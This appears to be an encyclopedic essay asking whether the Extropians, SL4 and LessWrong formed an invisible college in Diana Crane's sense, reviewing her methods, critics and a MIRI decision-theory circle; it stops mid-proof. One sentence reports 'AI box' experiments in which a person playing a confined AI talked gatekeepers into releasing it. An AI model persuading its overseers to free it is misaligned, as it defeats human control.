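# Were the early online AI risk groups "invisible colleges"? Diana Crane's concept tested on the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong

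## Invisible colleges and the early online AI risk groups

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers who work on the same narrow problems and keep one another informed through letters, drafts and conversation, mostly outside journals and official bodies. The American sociologist Diana Crane gave the term its standard meaning in *Invisible Colleges*, her 1972 book about university scientists. From the 1990s on, much early thinking about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence took place on two email lists, Extropians and SL4, and later on the website LessWrong. The people there mostly wrote outside journals, and many, unlike Crane's scientists, held no academic post. But they knew one another and argued over each other's drafts for years, so they resembled an invisible college, though how closely depends on what the term requires.

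### From Boyle's letters to Crane's definition

The phrase comes from Robert Boyle, later famous as a chemist. In October 1646, aged nineteen, he wrote to his former tutor in Paris that the "cornerstones" of the "Invisible (or as they term themselves the Philosophical) College" sometimes honoured him with their company. The University of St Andrews' *The Royal Society* quotes the letter, along with Boyle's remark that the college valued only knowledge with "a tendency to use".

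Historians disagree about whom Boyle meant. The traditional account, which the National Museum of Australia's *Royal Society's origins* follows, identifies the college with a circle of admirers of Francis Bacon who met from the mid-1640s to discuss his ideas and later founded the Royal Society. The mathematician John Wallis described such meetings, held weekly in London at a fixed hour from about 1645. The participants' agreement carried a penalty, and they contributed weekly towards the cost of experiments. On 28 November 1660, twelve men stayed on after an astronomy lecture by Christopher Wren and resolved to set up a formal society. Charles Webster's *New Light on the Invisible College* (1974) treats the identity of Boyle's group as unsolved, and counts among its members Benjamin Worsley, who was then petitioning Parliament about a new way of making saltpetre. Webster also observed that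 people now applied the name "almost indiscriminately" to any informal group of scientists, and he expected this to continue whatever historians concluded. The AI risk groups would qualify in that loose sense if their members count as scientists.

The modern, narrower sense begins with Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, and his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price estimated that the scientific literature had doubled every ten to fifteen years since Newton's time, and no one could follow even a single field by reading all of it. Harvey (2012), in *Invisible college*, an entry in a glossary of social research, reprints the passage in which Price described how leading scientists coped. They formed a select group of at most around a hundred people, small enough to manage through personal relationships. Members sent each other preprints, and even "pre-preprints"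 of results they had yet to reach. They were also good at getting invited to research centres and summer schools, where several of them could work together briefly before moving on to the next place. Over a few years, everyone who mattered in the field had worked with everyone else. They were more loyal to the group than to the university that paid them, and the group gave them standing among their peers.

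Two years later, Price (1965) proposed a way to find such groups from the outside in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, by looking at which papers cite which. Some citations scatter more or less at random over the whole archive of science. Others fall heavily on work a few years old and tie recent papers into clumps, with many more links within each clump than between clumps. A typical clump represented about a hundred authors, "give or take a factor of two", and Price thought it was often the invisible college in that field. He also found that roughly half of the literature came from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total, so in a country with a million publishing scientists, about a thousand would account for half of the papers.

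A cluster of citations, however, shows only that people read each other. Crane was one of a handful of researchers whom Price gathered for a small conference in his Yale office. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that they wanted to know whether scientists formed social groups in any meaningful sense or simply read each other's work without personal contact. She studied mathematicians and rural sociologists, using questionnaires as well as publication records, and concluded that the social groups were real.

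Crane's definition of an invisible college, as Harvey quotes it, is "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". The research area is everyone who publishes on some narrow problem, whether or not they have met, and the college is those among them who are in touch with one another. Elsewhere in the book, Crane specifies that a network of productive scientists links separate groups of collaborators. Most researchers in an area belong to a small cluster, typically around a prolific colleague, and the prolific colleagues know one another. Crane had already reported in a 1969 paper that a tie to even one of the highly productive scientists was enough to bring a less productive one into a large network of influence and communication. Without these few core scientists, the area would split into separate teams.

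Unlike Price's description, Crane's wording sets no limit of a hundred members and includes no circuit of summer schools, so a network whose members never met in person could satisfy it. But it is stricter than Price's in placing the college inside a research area, which for Crane consists of people who publish.

Crane also distinguished invisible colleges from schools, which she compared to religious sects. In a school, disciples accept a leader's system of ideas uncritically and reject outside influence. They may start their own journal, which spares them criticism from referees in other areas. The leaders of an invisible college, by contrast, bring in ideas from neighbouring fields, and Crane thought this openness essential to innovation. She later called her model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited. Others, including Leah Lievrouw and Alesia Zuccala, have since redefined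 "invisible college".

### The Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who believe humanity should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Their central figure was Max More, who studied at Oxford and then, as The Observer (1995) reported, left for Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, dates More's journal *Extropy* to 1988, the Extropy Institute to 1990 and the institute's email list to 1991. Perry Metzger started the list, and More (2001) described him in a later message to it, *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, as "once an incredibly prolific poster". The list ran into the early 2000s, and extropy-chat succeeded it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a tool that a LessWrong user released in 2026, contains about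 256,000 messages from the two lists, spanning twenty years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a dissatisfied subscriber, gave a good contemporary description of the Extropians list in April 1999, when he was nineteen and announcing his own list to its members. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the older list "as much as anything, the original parent" of the new one. He summed up its favourite subjects as spectacular technology, impressive feats of reasoning, anarcho-capitalist ethics and (sometimes heated) debate about policy in the remote future. At its best, he wrote, it was a group of very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also passed on the standing complaints that there was too little talk of what to do now, that nobody on the list had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

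His Singularitarian list was meant as the remedy. The Singularity, in the usage of these circles, is the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive technological change and prediction fails. Subscribers needed Yudkowsky's approval, and he sent philosophical debate back to the Extropians. The new list opened on 11 April 1999. (Its charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", and some chronologies repeat the date, but 11 March was a Thursday that year and 11 April a Sunday.)

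SL4 followed within a year. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for how much of the future a person can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that the scale measures what no longer shocks someone, not what they have heard of. A person at level two can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". Level four is the Singularity, with minds far beyond the human and the end of life as people know it. SL4 subscribers were supposed to be past amazement and ready to discuss details, and Yudkowsky ran the list accordingly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to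 repeating the basics.

The early messages were more mixed than that suggests. In March 2000 a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies, including intelligent robots, might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Three weeks later Greg A (2000), who signed as chief executive of a software firm, replied that his answer was to extend humanity's control of the universe through successive legions of automation, using the kind of technology his own company was developing.

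People could belong to the older and newer lists at the same time. The Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002. According to SL4's chat page from about 2004, the organisations sharing the server were not affiliated with one another, but there was "considerable overlap" among the people in their chat rooms. By then some of these people also had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000.

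Discussion began moving from email to the web in November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Yudkowsky as the other main author. Its early contributors included several former Extropians posters, such as Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, and academic economists and philosophers with no obvious tie to the lists. LessWrong grew out of this blog. Timelines records a test version on 26 February 2009 and general posting from 5 March, which is why accounts differ on the founding month. Yudkowsky founded the site and initially filled it with his own *Overcoming Bias* posts, arranged in "sequences" to be read in order. Its declared subject was human rationality. By 2011, SL4 had almost no activity. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, LessWrong declined after about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction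 and another leading contributor, Scott Alexander, moved to his own blog. A new team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017.

Three strands of the discussion concerned AI risk directly, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the main episodes. The first was "Friendly AI", the problem of building a machine that stays benevolent as it improves itself, on which Yudkowsky published a long treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. The second was whether people could keep a dangerous AI safely confined. Yudkowsky played the AI in "AI box" experiments in 2002 and 2005, and three gatekeepers let it out. The third was whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that the rest of the world could not keep up, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008.

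This line of thought turned to risk only later. The Singularitarians of 1999 wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Timelines places Yudkowsky's change of mind between 2000 and 2003, when he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Extropians list was older still and covered a much wider range of topics, so the label "AI risk group" fits only one thread of its discussion. If AI risk was a research area in Crane's sense, it took shape after the groups were already running.

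### The question

Price and Crane developed the concept by studying scientists with research training and university posts, whose journal papers sociologists could count. Most participants in the three groups were not in that position. They wrote emails, blog posts and essays on personal websites, usually without peer review.

The history of the term makes the lack of credentials and refereed publication less decisive than it looks. By the Royal Society's own account, its early Fellows were lawyers, merchants, physicians, aristocrats and landowners, and "were not professional scientists". The society had no journal until 1665 and did not begin refereeing papers until 1832. If these criteria rule out an internet group, they also rule out the circle traditionally called the invisible college. But the Extropians stood outside an established scientific profession, which did not yet exist in Boyle's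 time. Harvey points to a related weakness in the concept, which treats the circulation of work within a college as though that already made the work legitimate knowledge. This assumption does little harm when applied to university scientists, whose work is vetted elsewhere through journals and appointments, but applying it to a mailing list takes for granted the legitimacy that is in question.

There are four competing answers to whether the groups were an invisible college. The first is that they were, because Crane defined one by who communicates with whom about a shared problem, and they communicated constantly. The second is that they were not, because a college is part of a research area, and they published too little research to make up an area. The third is that they were a school, gathered around Yudkowsky's system of ideas and writing mainly in venues that he or his associates controlled.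 The fourth is that Crane's categories, which she drew from professional science, fit the groups too badly to be useful, and that another label, such as subculture or epistemic community (a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a policy aim), describes them better.

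## What Crane measured and how well it held up

Each of these answers depends on what Crane found in two research areas. Harvey reports that for the 1972 book, Crane studied 221 authors in rural sociology and 102 in mathematics. The sociologists had all published on how farmers adopt new methods, and the mathematicians on finite groups, a topic in algebra. She used questionnaires to ask them whom they dealt with, and their publications to see whom they wrote with or cited.

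### The rural sociologists

Crane published the rural sociology results first, in *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969). The paper sets two tests for whether a research area has any social organisation. People who have published in the area should have more ties with one another than with people who have not, and they should differ in how much they take part. These ties are sociometric, meaning that one person names another as a collaborator, teacher, influence or source of information.

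Crane sorted the authors into five subgroups by how many papers they had published on the problem and whether they were still working on it. *Diana Crane* (2011), a detailed summary of the paper on a blog about science and society, lists the subgroups.

| Subgroup | Papers in the area | Still working in it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | more than 10 | yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | yes | 11 |
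| Aspirants | fewer than 4 | yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | no | 9 |
| Transients | fewer than 4 | no | 86 |

These add up to 147 people, two-thirds of the 221 authors. The other third may be people who never returned the questionnaire. Of the 147, four in five had published fewer than four papers on the problem, and nearly two-thirds had left it. People who had published more were more likely to have stayed. All eight in the top band had stayed, compared with eleven of the twenty in the middle band and 33 of the 119 in the bottom one. This is partly because people who leave early have less time to publish. Still, a research area in Crane's sense can consist mostly of people who work on the problem for a while and leave, with only a few who stay and publish a lot.

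The area seemed to fail the first test, because only 49 per cent of the respondents' choices went to people who had published in it and the rest went to outsiders. Crane argued that the outside choices were too scattered for any group of outsiders to have influenced the area as its own members did. Outsiders were less likely than insiders to receive more than two mentions, and only one received more than ten. The sizes of the two populations also support her case. There were only a couple of hundred insiders, while the outsiders included everyone else a rural sociologist might learn from, so even a roughly equal split gave each insider a far better chance of a mention than each outsider. But the area was plainly not closed, so it would be wrong to disqualify another group because its members had many ties elsewhere.

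The second test gave a clearer result. The eight high producers had close ties with one another and with outsiders, whereas one of the less productive subgroups had few ties of either kind. The high producers were at the center of the network because members of the other subgroups named them so often. They had also co-written papers with many others in the area and supervised the theses of some of them.

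### Counting indirect ties

Nobody in a research area knows everybody, so a list of direct ties understates how far influence can spread. Crane counted indirect ties using a method devised by the sociologist James Coleman. It starts with a matrix of everyone's choices, with a row for each person who chooses and a column for each person they might choose. Each cell contains a 1 if the first person chose the second and a 0 if they did not.

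Suppose there are four people. A names B, while B, C and D each name A.

| Chooser | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes from each person to each other person.

| Chooser | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
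| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To get the entry for C and B, we multiply C's choice of each possible go-between by that go-between's choice of B, then add up the results. Only A contributes anything, because C names A and A names B, and 1 × 1 = 1. So C reaches B through A, and D does the same. The entries for A with A and B with B are 1 because A and B name each other, so a chain from either one leads back in two steps. Multiplying this second table by the first gives the first table back, so longer chains lead to nobody new.

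Nobody names C or D, so no route leads to them. If one treats every tie as running both ways, C and D also reach each other through A, and all four people belong to one network.

Removing A leaves only zeros, with no direct or indirect ties, because B, C and D named nobody else. Removing D instead eliminates only D's own choice, and C still reaches B through A.

In Crane's data the high producers were in A's position, so a tie to just one of them could bring a less productive scientist into the large network. Coleman's method does not measure how much anyone has published. Crane counted papers separately and found that the people who held the network together also wrote the most. A mailing list might instead depend on an organiser who knows everyone but writes very little, in which case it would have a centre but no core in Crane's sense.

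Crane compared the result to a social circle, Charles Kadushin's term for a group with shared interests, fuzzy edges, no formal leader and many indirect ties. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of how social network research became its own field, describes the structure Crane found as a hierarchy, in which collaborating groups sit below the invisible college, the network of the groups' leaders. Most of the 147 rural sociologists were therefore in the research area but outside the college, or at most on its edge.

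Crane also thought that a core maintains a research area's direction. In a passage of her 1972 book that Harvey quotes, she argued that core scientists and core journals repeat certain ideas often enough for everyone interested to receive at least some of the important ones. A scientist's position in the network affected how much existing research they knew about and how soon they heard of new work.

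### How an area grows and declines

Crane wanted the network to explain the growth of knowledge as well as the flow of messages. She took over from Price the claim that science grows along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. In its usual form the curve follows the equation

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of authors so far, K is the number the area will eventually have, and r is the rate at which existing authors draw in new ones. Take an area that will end with 221 authors, and let r be 0.2 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. When 11 people have published, the area gains about two new authors a year. At the half-way point it gains eleven. By the time it has 200 authors it gains only about four, because there are few potential recruits left.

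The same equation describes the spread of a rumour or an infection, where each new case comes from contact with an earlier one. Crane therefore read the curve as a sign of personal influence. If people took up a problem without meeting anyone who worked on it, they would arrive at a roughly constant rate, and the total would rise in a straight line. According to Harvey, Crane held that fields with little personal contact do grow this way.

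Rural sociologists were studying how new practices spread from farmer to farmer, and Crane asked whether new ideas spread among the sociologists in the same way. She published that part of the work in French, under the name Diana Crane-Hervé. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) covered every publication in the area over twenty-five years. About a third of the innovations dated from the early stage, when only 5 per cent of the authors had published. These were probably the same 221 authors, in which case 5 per cent is about eleven people.

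The innovations that others used most appeared to have spread by personal influence, through a steadily growing network of adopters. To spread this way, an innovation had to be linked in some way to scientists who were already highly visible in the area. In the area's last decade of activity, people produced and accepted fewer innovations, which Crane took as a sign of growing resistance to new ideas.

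The one-third figure shows that a very small group can do much of the original work before there is a recognisable field. The group may not have been exceptionally able, since the easiest discoveries are still available to the first people who work on a problem.

*Two Methods in Search of a Substance* (Coser, 1975) summarises the life cycle that Crane built from these findings. Important discoveries first provide models for later work and attract enthusiasts. A few highly productive scientists then recruit and train students, set research priorities and keep in informal contact with one another, and both membership and publication grow rapidly. Eventually the founding ideas run out. People leave, and those who remain turn to narrow questions, often with very refined methods. The area fades unless someone produces a new theoretical lead. Coser added that Crane's findings apply to sub-fields,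 not whole disciplines. By the same reasoning, the cycle could apply to the discussion of AI risk on the Extropians list, but hardly to the whole list, which also covered cryonics, economics and space travel.

The rural sociologists followed roughly this course. *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers, 1995) traces the work from two Iowa State University sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, to an invisible college of rural sociologists in the Midwest in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to a larger, multidisciplinary field. By the late 1960s the rural sociologists had lost interest. One reason was that they thought they had answered most of the interesting questions, as Crane's model would predict. The other was that American farms were producing too much, and support for studying the spread of new farming methods disappeared. Crane's model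 doesn't account for this second cause, which came from outside the network.

### Whether the curve fits

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom doubted the growth model in his review of Crane's book. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin 1985), a survey of the research that Crane's book inspired, quotes the review at length. Hagstrom called the theory "simple, too simple in fact", and pointed out that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well as a logistic curve did.

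In the equation, the term in brackets is close to 1 while N is small, so growth is almost exponential. Around the mid-point the curve is nearly straight. Researchers can distinguish the logistic from its rivals only when an area has visibly levelled off, and even then a loss of funding could have flattened the curve. This is a problem for Crane because she attributes the different shapes to different causes. If a straight line fits as well as an S-curve, the graph is no evidence that personal contact drove the growth. Harvey makes the related objection that the reasoning is circular, because invisible colleges are said to produce rapid growth and rapid growth is then taken as a sign that a college exists.

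Hagstrom's second reservation matters more for the AI risk groups. Crane measured how well connected her networks were and suggested that such networks are necessary for growth. Hagstrom noted, however, that an area may look weakly organised because a sociologist has caught it very early or very late, or because it has no institutional home in its discipline. In 2000, AI risk was very new and had no home in any discipline. Hagstrom's remark would lead us to expect a loose network at that date, and we could infer little from it about whether a college formed later.

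He also complained that Crane said almost nothing about the ideas in either area or the people who held them. Crane did not dispute this, and wrote in her 1989 retrospective that the early studies had concentrated on how scientists communicate and much less on what they communicate.

### Where an area ends

A research area has no natural boundary, so someone has to decide which papers belong to it. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar argued that the growth in Crane's curves might therefore come from how she counted, because a different rule for including papers would give a curve of a different shape. Chubin extended the criticism to people, arguing that "membership" in a specialty depends on the observer's definition and may be only an assumption that the observer treats as real.

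Crane's results depended partly on where she drew the boundary of the research area. If she had included neighbouring branches of sociology, some of the outsiders who received 51 per cent of the choices would have counted as insiders, and the same contacts would have produced a different result on her first test. The choice of boundary also matters for the three groups. Counting everyone who posted to the Extropians list, only those who posted about AI, or those who published papers on AI risk would each give a different set of people, and quite possibly a different core.

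Chubin also warned that counting publications tends to make a few persistent authors look central and a larger, shifting set look peripheral, which may lead readers to conclude that the peripheral authors contributed nothing important. Crane had evidence beyond the counts, because her respondents also named the high producers. This supports her finding about the core more than it supports her growth curve. But she chose her respondents by looking at who had published, so a person who influenced the area without publishing in it could appear only as an outsider.

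By the mid-1980s the literature had about fifteen rival names for groups of this kind, from "coherent group" to "cognitive region". Chubin thought only "invisible college" had come into wide use, but he would have preferred a version of Kadushin's circles, which he found less rigid.

### What questionnaires miss

Harry Collins questioned how ties between scientists were measured. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he argued that all scientific knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that people know how to do something without being able to state the rules, and often without knowing where they learned it. For example, a man can sensibly say that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week. A chart of who named whom as a source therefore records only the knowledge that people can put into words.

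Collins illustrated the argument with the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

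Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports to hand. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the device, and both failed. Even the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one of the laboratories that tried could not do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

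He had found the seven British laboratories by asking each one for the names of others. As a check, he tried three other methods. A questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country located three of the seven, a search of research grant applications located four, and a search for papers that cited the original articles located only one. The laser had been public for just eighteen months, so few papers had had time to appear, but anyone mapping the area from citations in 1971 would have missed six of the seven laboratories.

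Collins doubted questionnaires even for knowledge that people can put into words. Crane thought a questionnaire would probably identify a scientist's most important influences. But the sociologist Mark Granovetter had recently argued that ideas cross from one group to another mainly through weak ties, between people who barely know each other, and respondents are least likely to recall those contacts.

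Crane had anticipated some of this. In a passage that Collins reproduces, she granted that citations measure intellectual debts only approximately, and that scientists may remember their dealings with prestigious colleagues and forget the others. She used these measures anyway because nothing equally good was available. The bias in memory matters because it would inflate the number of mentions for the same productive scientists she found at the centre. In her favour, she also asked about teachers, and Collins agreed that tacit knowledge may pass from teacher to student. But he objected that she never showed the networks of teaching, collaboration and influence separately, so readers could not check whether the same people were central in each.

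Collins's results partly resemble Crane's, and he did not deny that scientists form social circles. One government laboratory, which he called Grimbledon, was far enough ahead to help the rest without fear of losing its lead. The other six competed and kept their distance from one another. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among them, the two laboratories had not heard of each other in connection with the laser. The British network was a star with Grimbledon in the middle, much like A in the example above. Nearly all the links through which the laboratories had learned also came from friendship or earlier acquaintance.

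It is less certain how far Collins's criticism applies outside laboratories. He believed that it held for theoretical work too, but he acknowledged studies in which theorists said they learned little outside formal channels. The three groups argued about ideas, mostly in writing, so more of what their members exchanged was put into words than in a laboratory. Their archives also preserve chance exchanges that members would have forgotten by the time they received a questionnaire, but not what members learned from each other in person or in private correspondence.

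### Crane's own verdict

Looking back in 1989, Crane called the model speculative and named a weakness that her critics had said little about. The model describes change over time, but each of the studies behind it had looked at a research area at a single point, so she had inferred the life cycle more than she had observed it. She still maintained that later studies had mostly supported the book. As evidence she cited a 1975 article by Michael Mulkay, Gilbert and Woolgar, two of whom had criticized her counting.

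The finding that a few productive people hold a research area together has held up better against these objections than the theory of growth. Hagstrom's point about the curves does not affect it, and Collins's laser network also had a centre. But the finding is based on only eight high producers in one branch of sociology and a second case from mathematics.

### What a group must show

On Crane's account, a group counts as an invisible college if it has the following features.

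1. It belongs to a research area. People publish on one narrow problem, and the group is the part of that population whose members are in touch with one another.
2. Its members have personal ties as well as reading each other's work. They exchange ideas and drafts, collaborate, or teach one another. They may have just as many ties to outsiders, provided that no outside group has comparable influence on them.
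3. Output is very uneven. A few people publish far more than the rest and stay with the problem for years, while most contribute a little and move on.
4. Those few productive people form the core that connects the others. They know one another and link separate groups of collaborators, so that without them the network would break up. A popular organiser who produces little does not meet this condition, and neither does a single leader with followers.
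5. The core recruits newcomers and influences what they work on, and it does so through training, example and informal contact.
6. Ideas come in from other research areas, often through the core. A group that shuts them out is closer to what Crane called a school.
7. New ideas spread by personal contact, and the area grows quickly and later declines as its questions run out. After Hagstrom's criticism this can only be supporting evidence, and a group that meets the other six conditions should not fail for want of an S-shaped curve.

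## The case for and against calling the groups invisible colleges

Crane's conditions are demanding, and later writers dropped several of them, so whether the three groups qualify depends first on whose definition one applies.

In the mid-1960s Price and Donald Beaver described an invisible college as an elite, the "power group of everybody who is really somebody in a field". Crane kept the most productive scientists at the centre but included others who were in touch with them. In 1990 the communication scholar Leah Lievrouw went further and defined the college by communication alone, as informal exchange among scholars or researchers with a shared interest, whether or not a formal institution backs them. In 2006 the information scientist Alesia Zuccala restored some of the structure by defining a college as a set of scholars who interact over a common specialty, often publish on it, and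 may belong to research institutions that are far apart.

| Definition | What makes an invisible college | Whether the three groups fit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Up to about a hundred leading scientists who exchange results before publication | No. They were far too open, and few participants were leading scientists |
| Crane | Researchers in one area who are in touch, with the most productive linking the rest | Only the minority who published on AI risk could belong |
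| Lievrouw | Informal communication among scholars or researchers with a shared interest | Yes, if the participants count as researchers |
| Zuccala | Interacting scholars in one specialty who often publish and may work far apart | In part. They interacted over long distances, but most did not publish |

The groups fit Lievrouw's definition best, partly because it excludes so little. A society of amateur astronomers would also meet it if its members counted as researchers. The economist Paul David used the term just as broadly in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (1997), applying it to the informal networks through which scientists pass on knowledge, including skills nobody has written down. On either usage, the only open question is whether people on the lists were doing research, and knowing that they were would tell us little about how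 they were organised. Crane's definition is harder to meet, and knowing that a group meets it tells us more about the group.

### Scattered people with a common problem

One argument for the label is that the lists brought together people who had few other ways to find one another. Few participants would have found anyone at their own university or firm who worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Robin Hanson joined the Extropians list when it opened in 1991, and Nick Bostrom, later the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined in 1995 while studying in Sweden.

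They also criticised one another's work in some detail. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on an essay about the Singularity by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky thought that Max More's comments underestimated how different from humans an AI would be. He began a reply, which by 2000 had grown into his first long treatment of friendly superintelligence. If Crane had sent Yudkowsky a questionnaire, he could reasonably have named More as an influence despite disagreeing with him.

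Some of the ideas later appeared in academic publications. List members discussed Friendly AI years before Yudkowsky published a chapter on it in 2008. They also discussed "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, years before Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published an article on it in 2012. In this respect the lists worked as Price said colleges do, since ideas circulated informally well before they were formally published, though the delay was years rather than the months Price's scientists waited.

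Participants met in person too. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses first discussed founding the Singularity Institute at a gathering in May 2000, and the institute ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users lived and worked together in a house in Santa Clara, California. The institute afterwards posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* on LessWrong, inviting more people to come and work on projects that included decision theory. These stays resemble the summer schools and research centres Price described, except that one small organisation hosted nearly all of them.

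A few people connected the groups to one another. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, posted on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. For most of that time he also wrote on a separate list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and he sketched an early version of his decision theory there in 2006. Hal Finney, who took part in both the Extropians and *Overcoming Bias*, had raised related ideas in a mailing list discussion in 2002.

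All this shows a lasting network with some people who connected its parts, but not that these people were also its most productive researchers, as Crane's account requires. To test that, we need a smaller group with a narrower problem and a record of what it produced.

### The decision theory list

The circle that best matches Crane's account worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky took up the subject because he thought a safe AI would need a sound theory of choice, and the standard theories gave odd results for agents whose behaviour others can predict.

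*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* sets out the main positions. Causal decision theory, the dominant view among philosophers, recommends the action with the best causal consequences. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed on LessWrong in August 2009, recommends the action one would have committed to before making any observations.

A puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009 shows how causal and updateless decision theory differ. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gains you nothing, so an agent following causal decision theory refuses. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average.

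The LessWrong discussions led to a workshop and then to a private mailing list, which was running by April 2010. That month Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* had covered similar problems in 2006, sent the list a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. In Drescher's version, you have enough computing power to simulate the predictor and learn what it did. Whatever the simulation shows, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves the closed box empty and you end up with $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation could have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

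Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier scenarios that had the same difficulty, and said he had only distilled them. Vladimir Slepnev then worked out a formal version, and Dai had a tentative theory that solved it. Crane's questionnaires were meant to detect exchanges like this one, which took place largely out of public view. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Slepnev published the puzzle on LessWrong in May 2011, thirteen months after it reached the list. Dai proposed a revised theory to the list in 2011, and the first public description came in September 2013.

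### Who belonged

Because the list was private, the best evidence of membership comes from meetings. MIRI's *Research Workshops* names eleven participants in a decision theory workshop in Berkeley in September 2013: Dai, Drescher, Slepnev, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, Paul Christiano, Cameron Freer, Patrick LaVictoire, Ilya Shpitser, Nisan Stiennon and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Six of them gave a university as their affiliation, so the circle included academics as well as outsiders.

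The meeting was the fourth of seven that MIRI held on logic, probability and reflection between November 2012 and May 2014. The seven attendance lists include 35 people, 20 of whom came only once. Five came at least four times: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Benya Fallenstein, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. Crane found the same uneven pattern among the rural sociologists.

The same five also wrote the circle's best-known paper with LaVictoire, who attended three of the workshops. But the circle depended on them less than Crane's networks depended on their high producers. If we remove all five, the first workshop disappears, since nobody else attended it, but people such as LaVictoire and Freer still connect the other six workshops. The comparison is rough because counting attendance treats everyone at a workshop as tied to everyone else there, which makes any network look sturdier than it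 is. MIRI also hosted the meetings, so the attendance lists partly reflect whom it could bring to Berkeley or Oxford.

### What the circle produced

The joint paper concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In one version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program for this version in the 1980s that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly.

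Slepnev found a more flexible solution but never published his draft describing it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduced his proof with his permission. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it is not obvious that either will find a proof.

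The proof takes two steps. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write □P for "there is a proof of P".

1. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true: □P → P. Anyone who reads the source code can prove this implication.
2. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that whenever a system of arithmetic can prove □P → P, it can also prove P.

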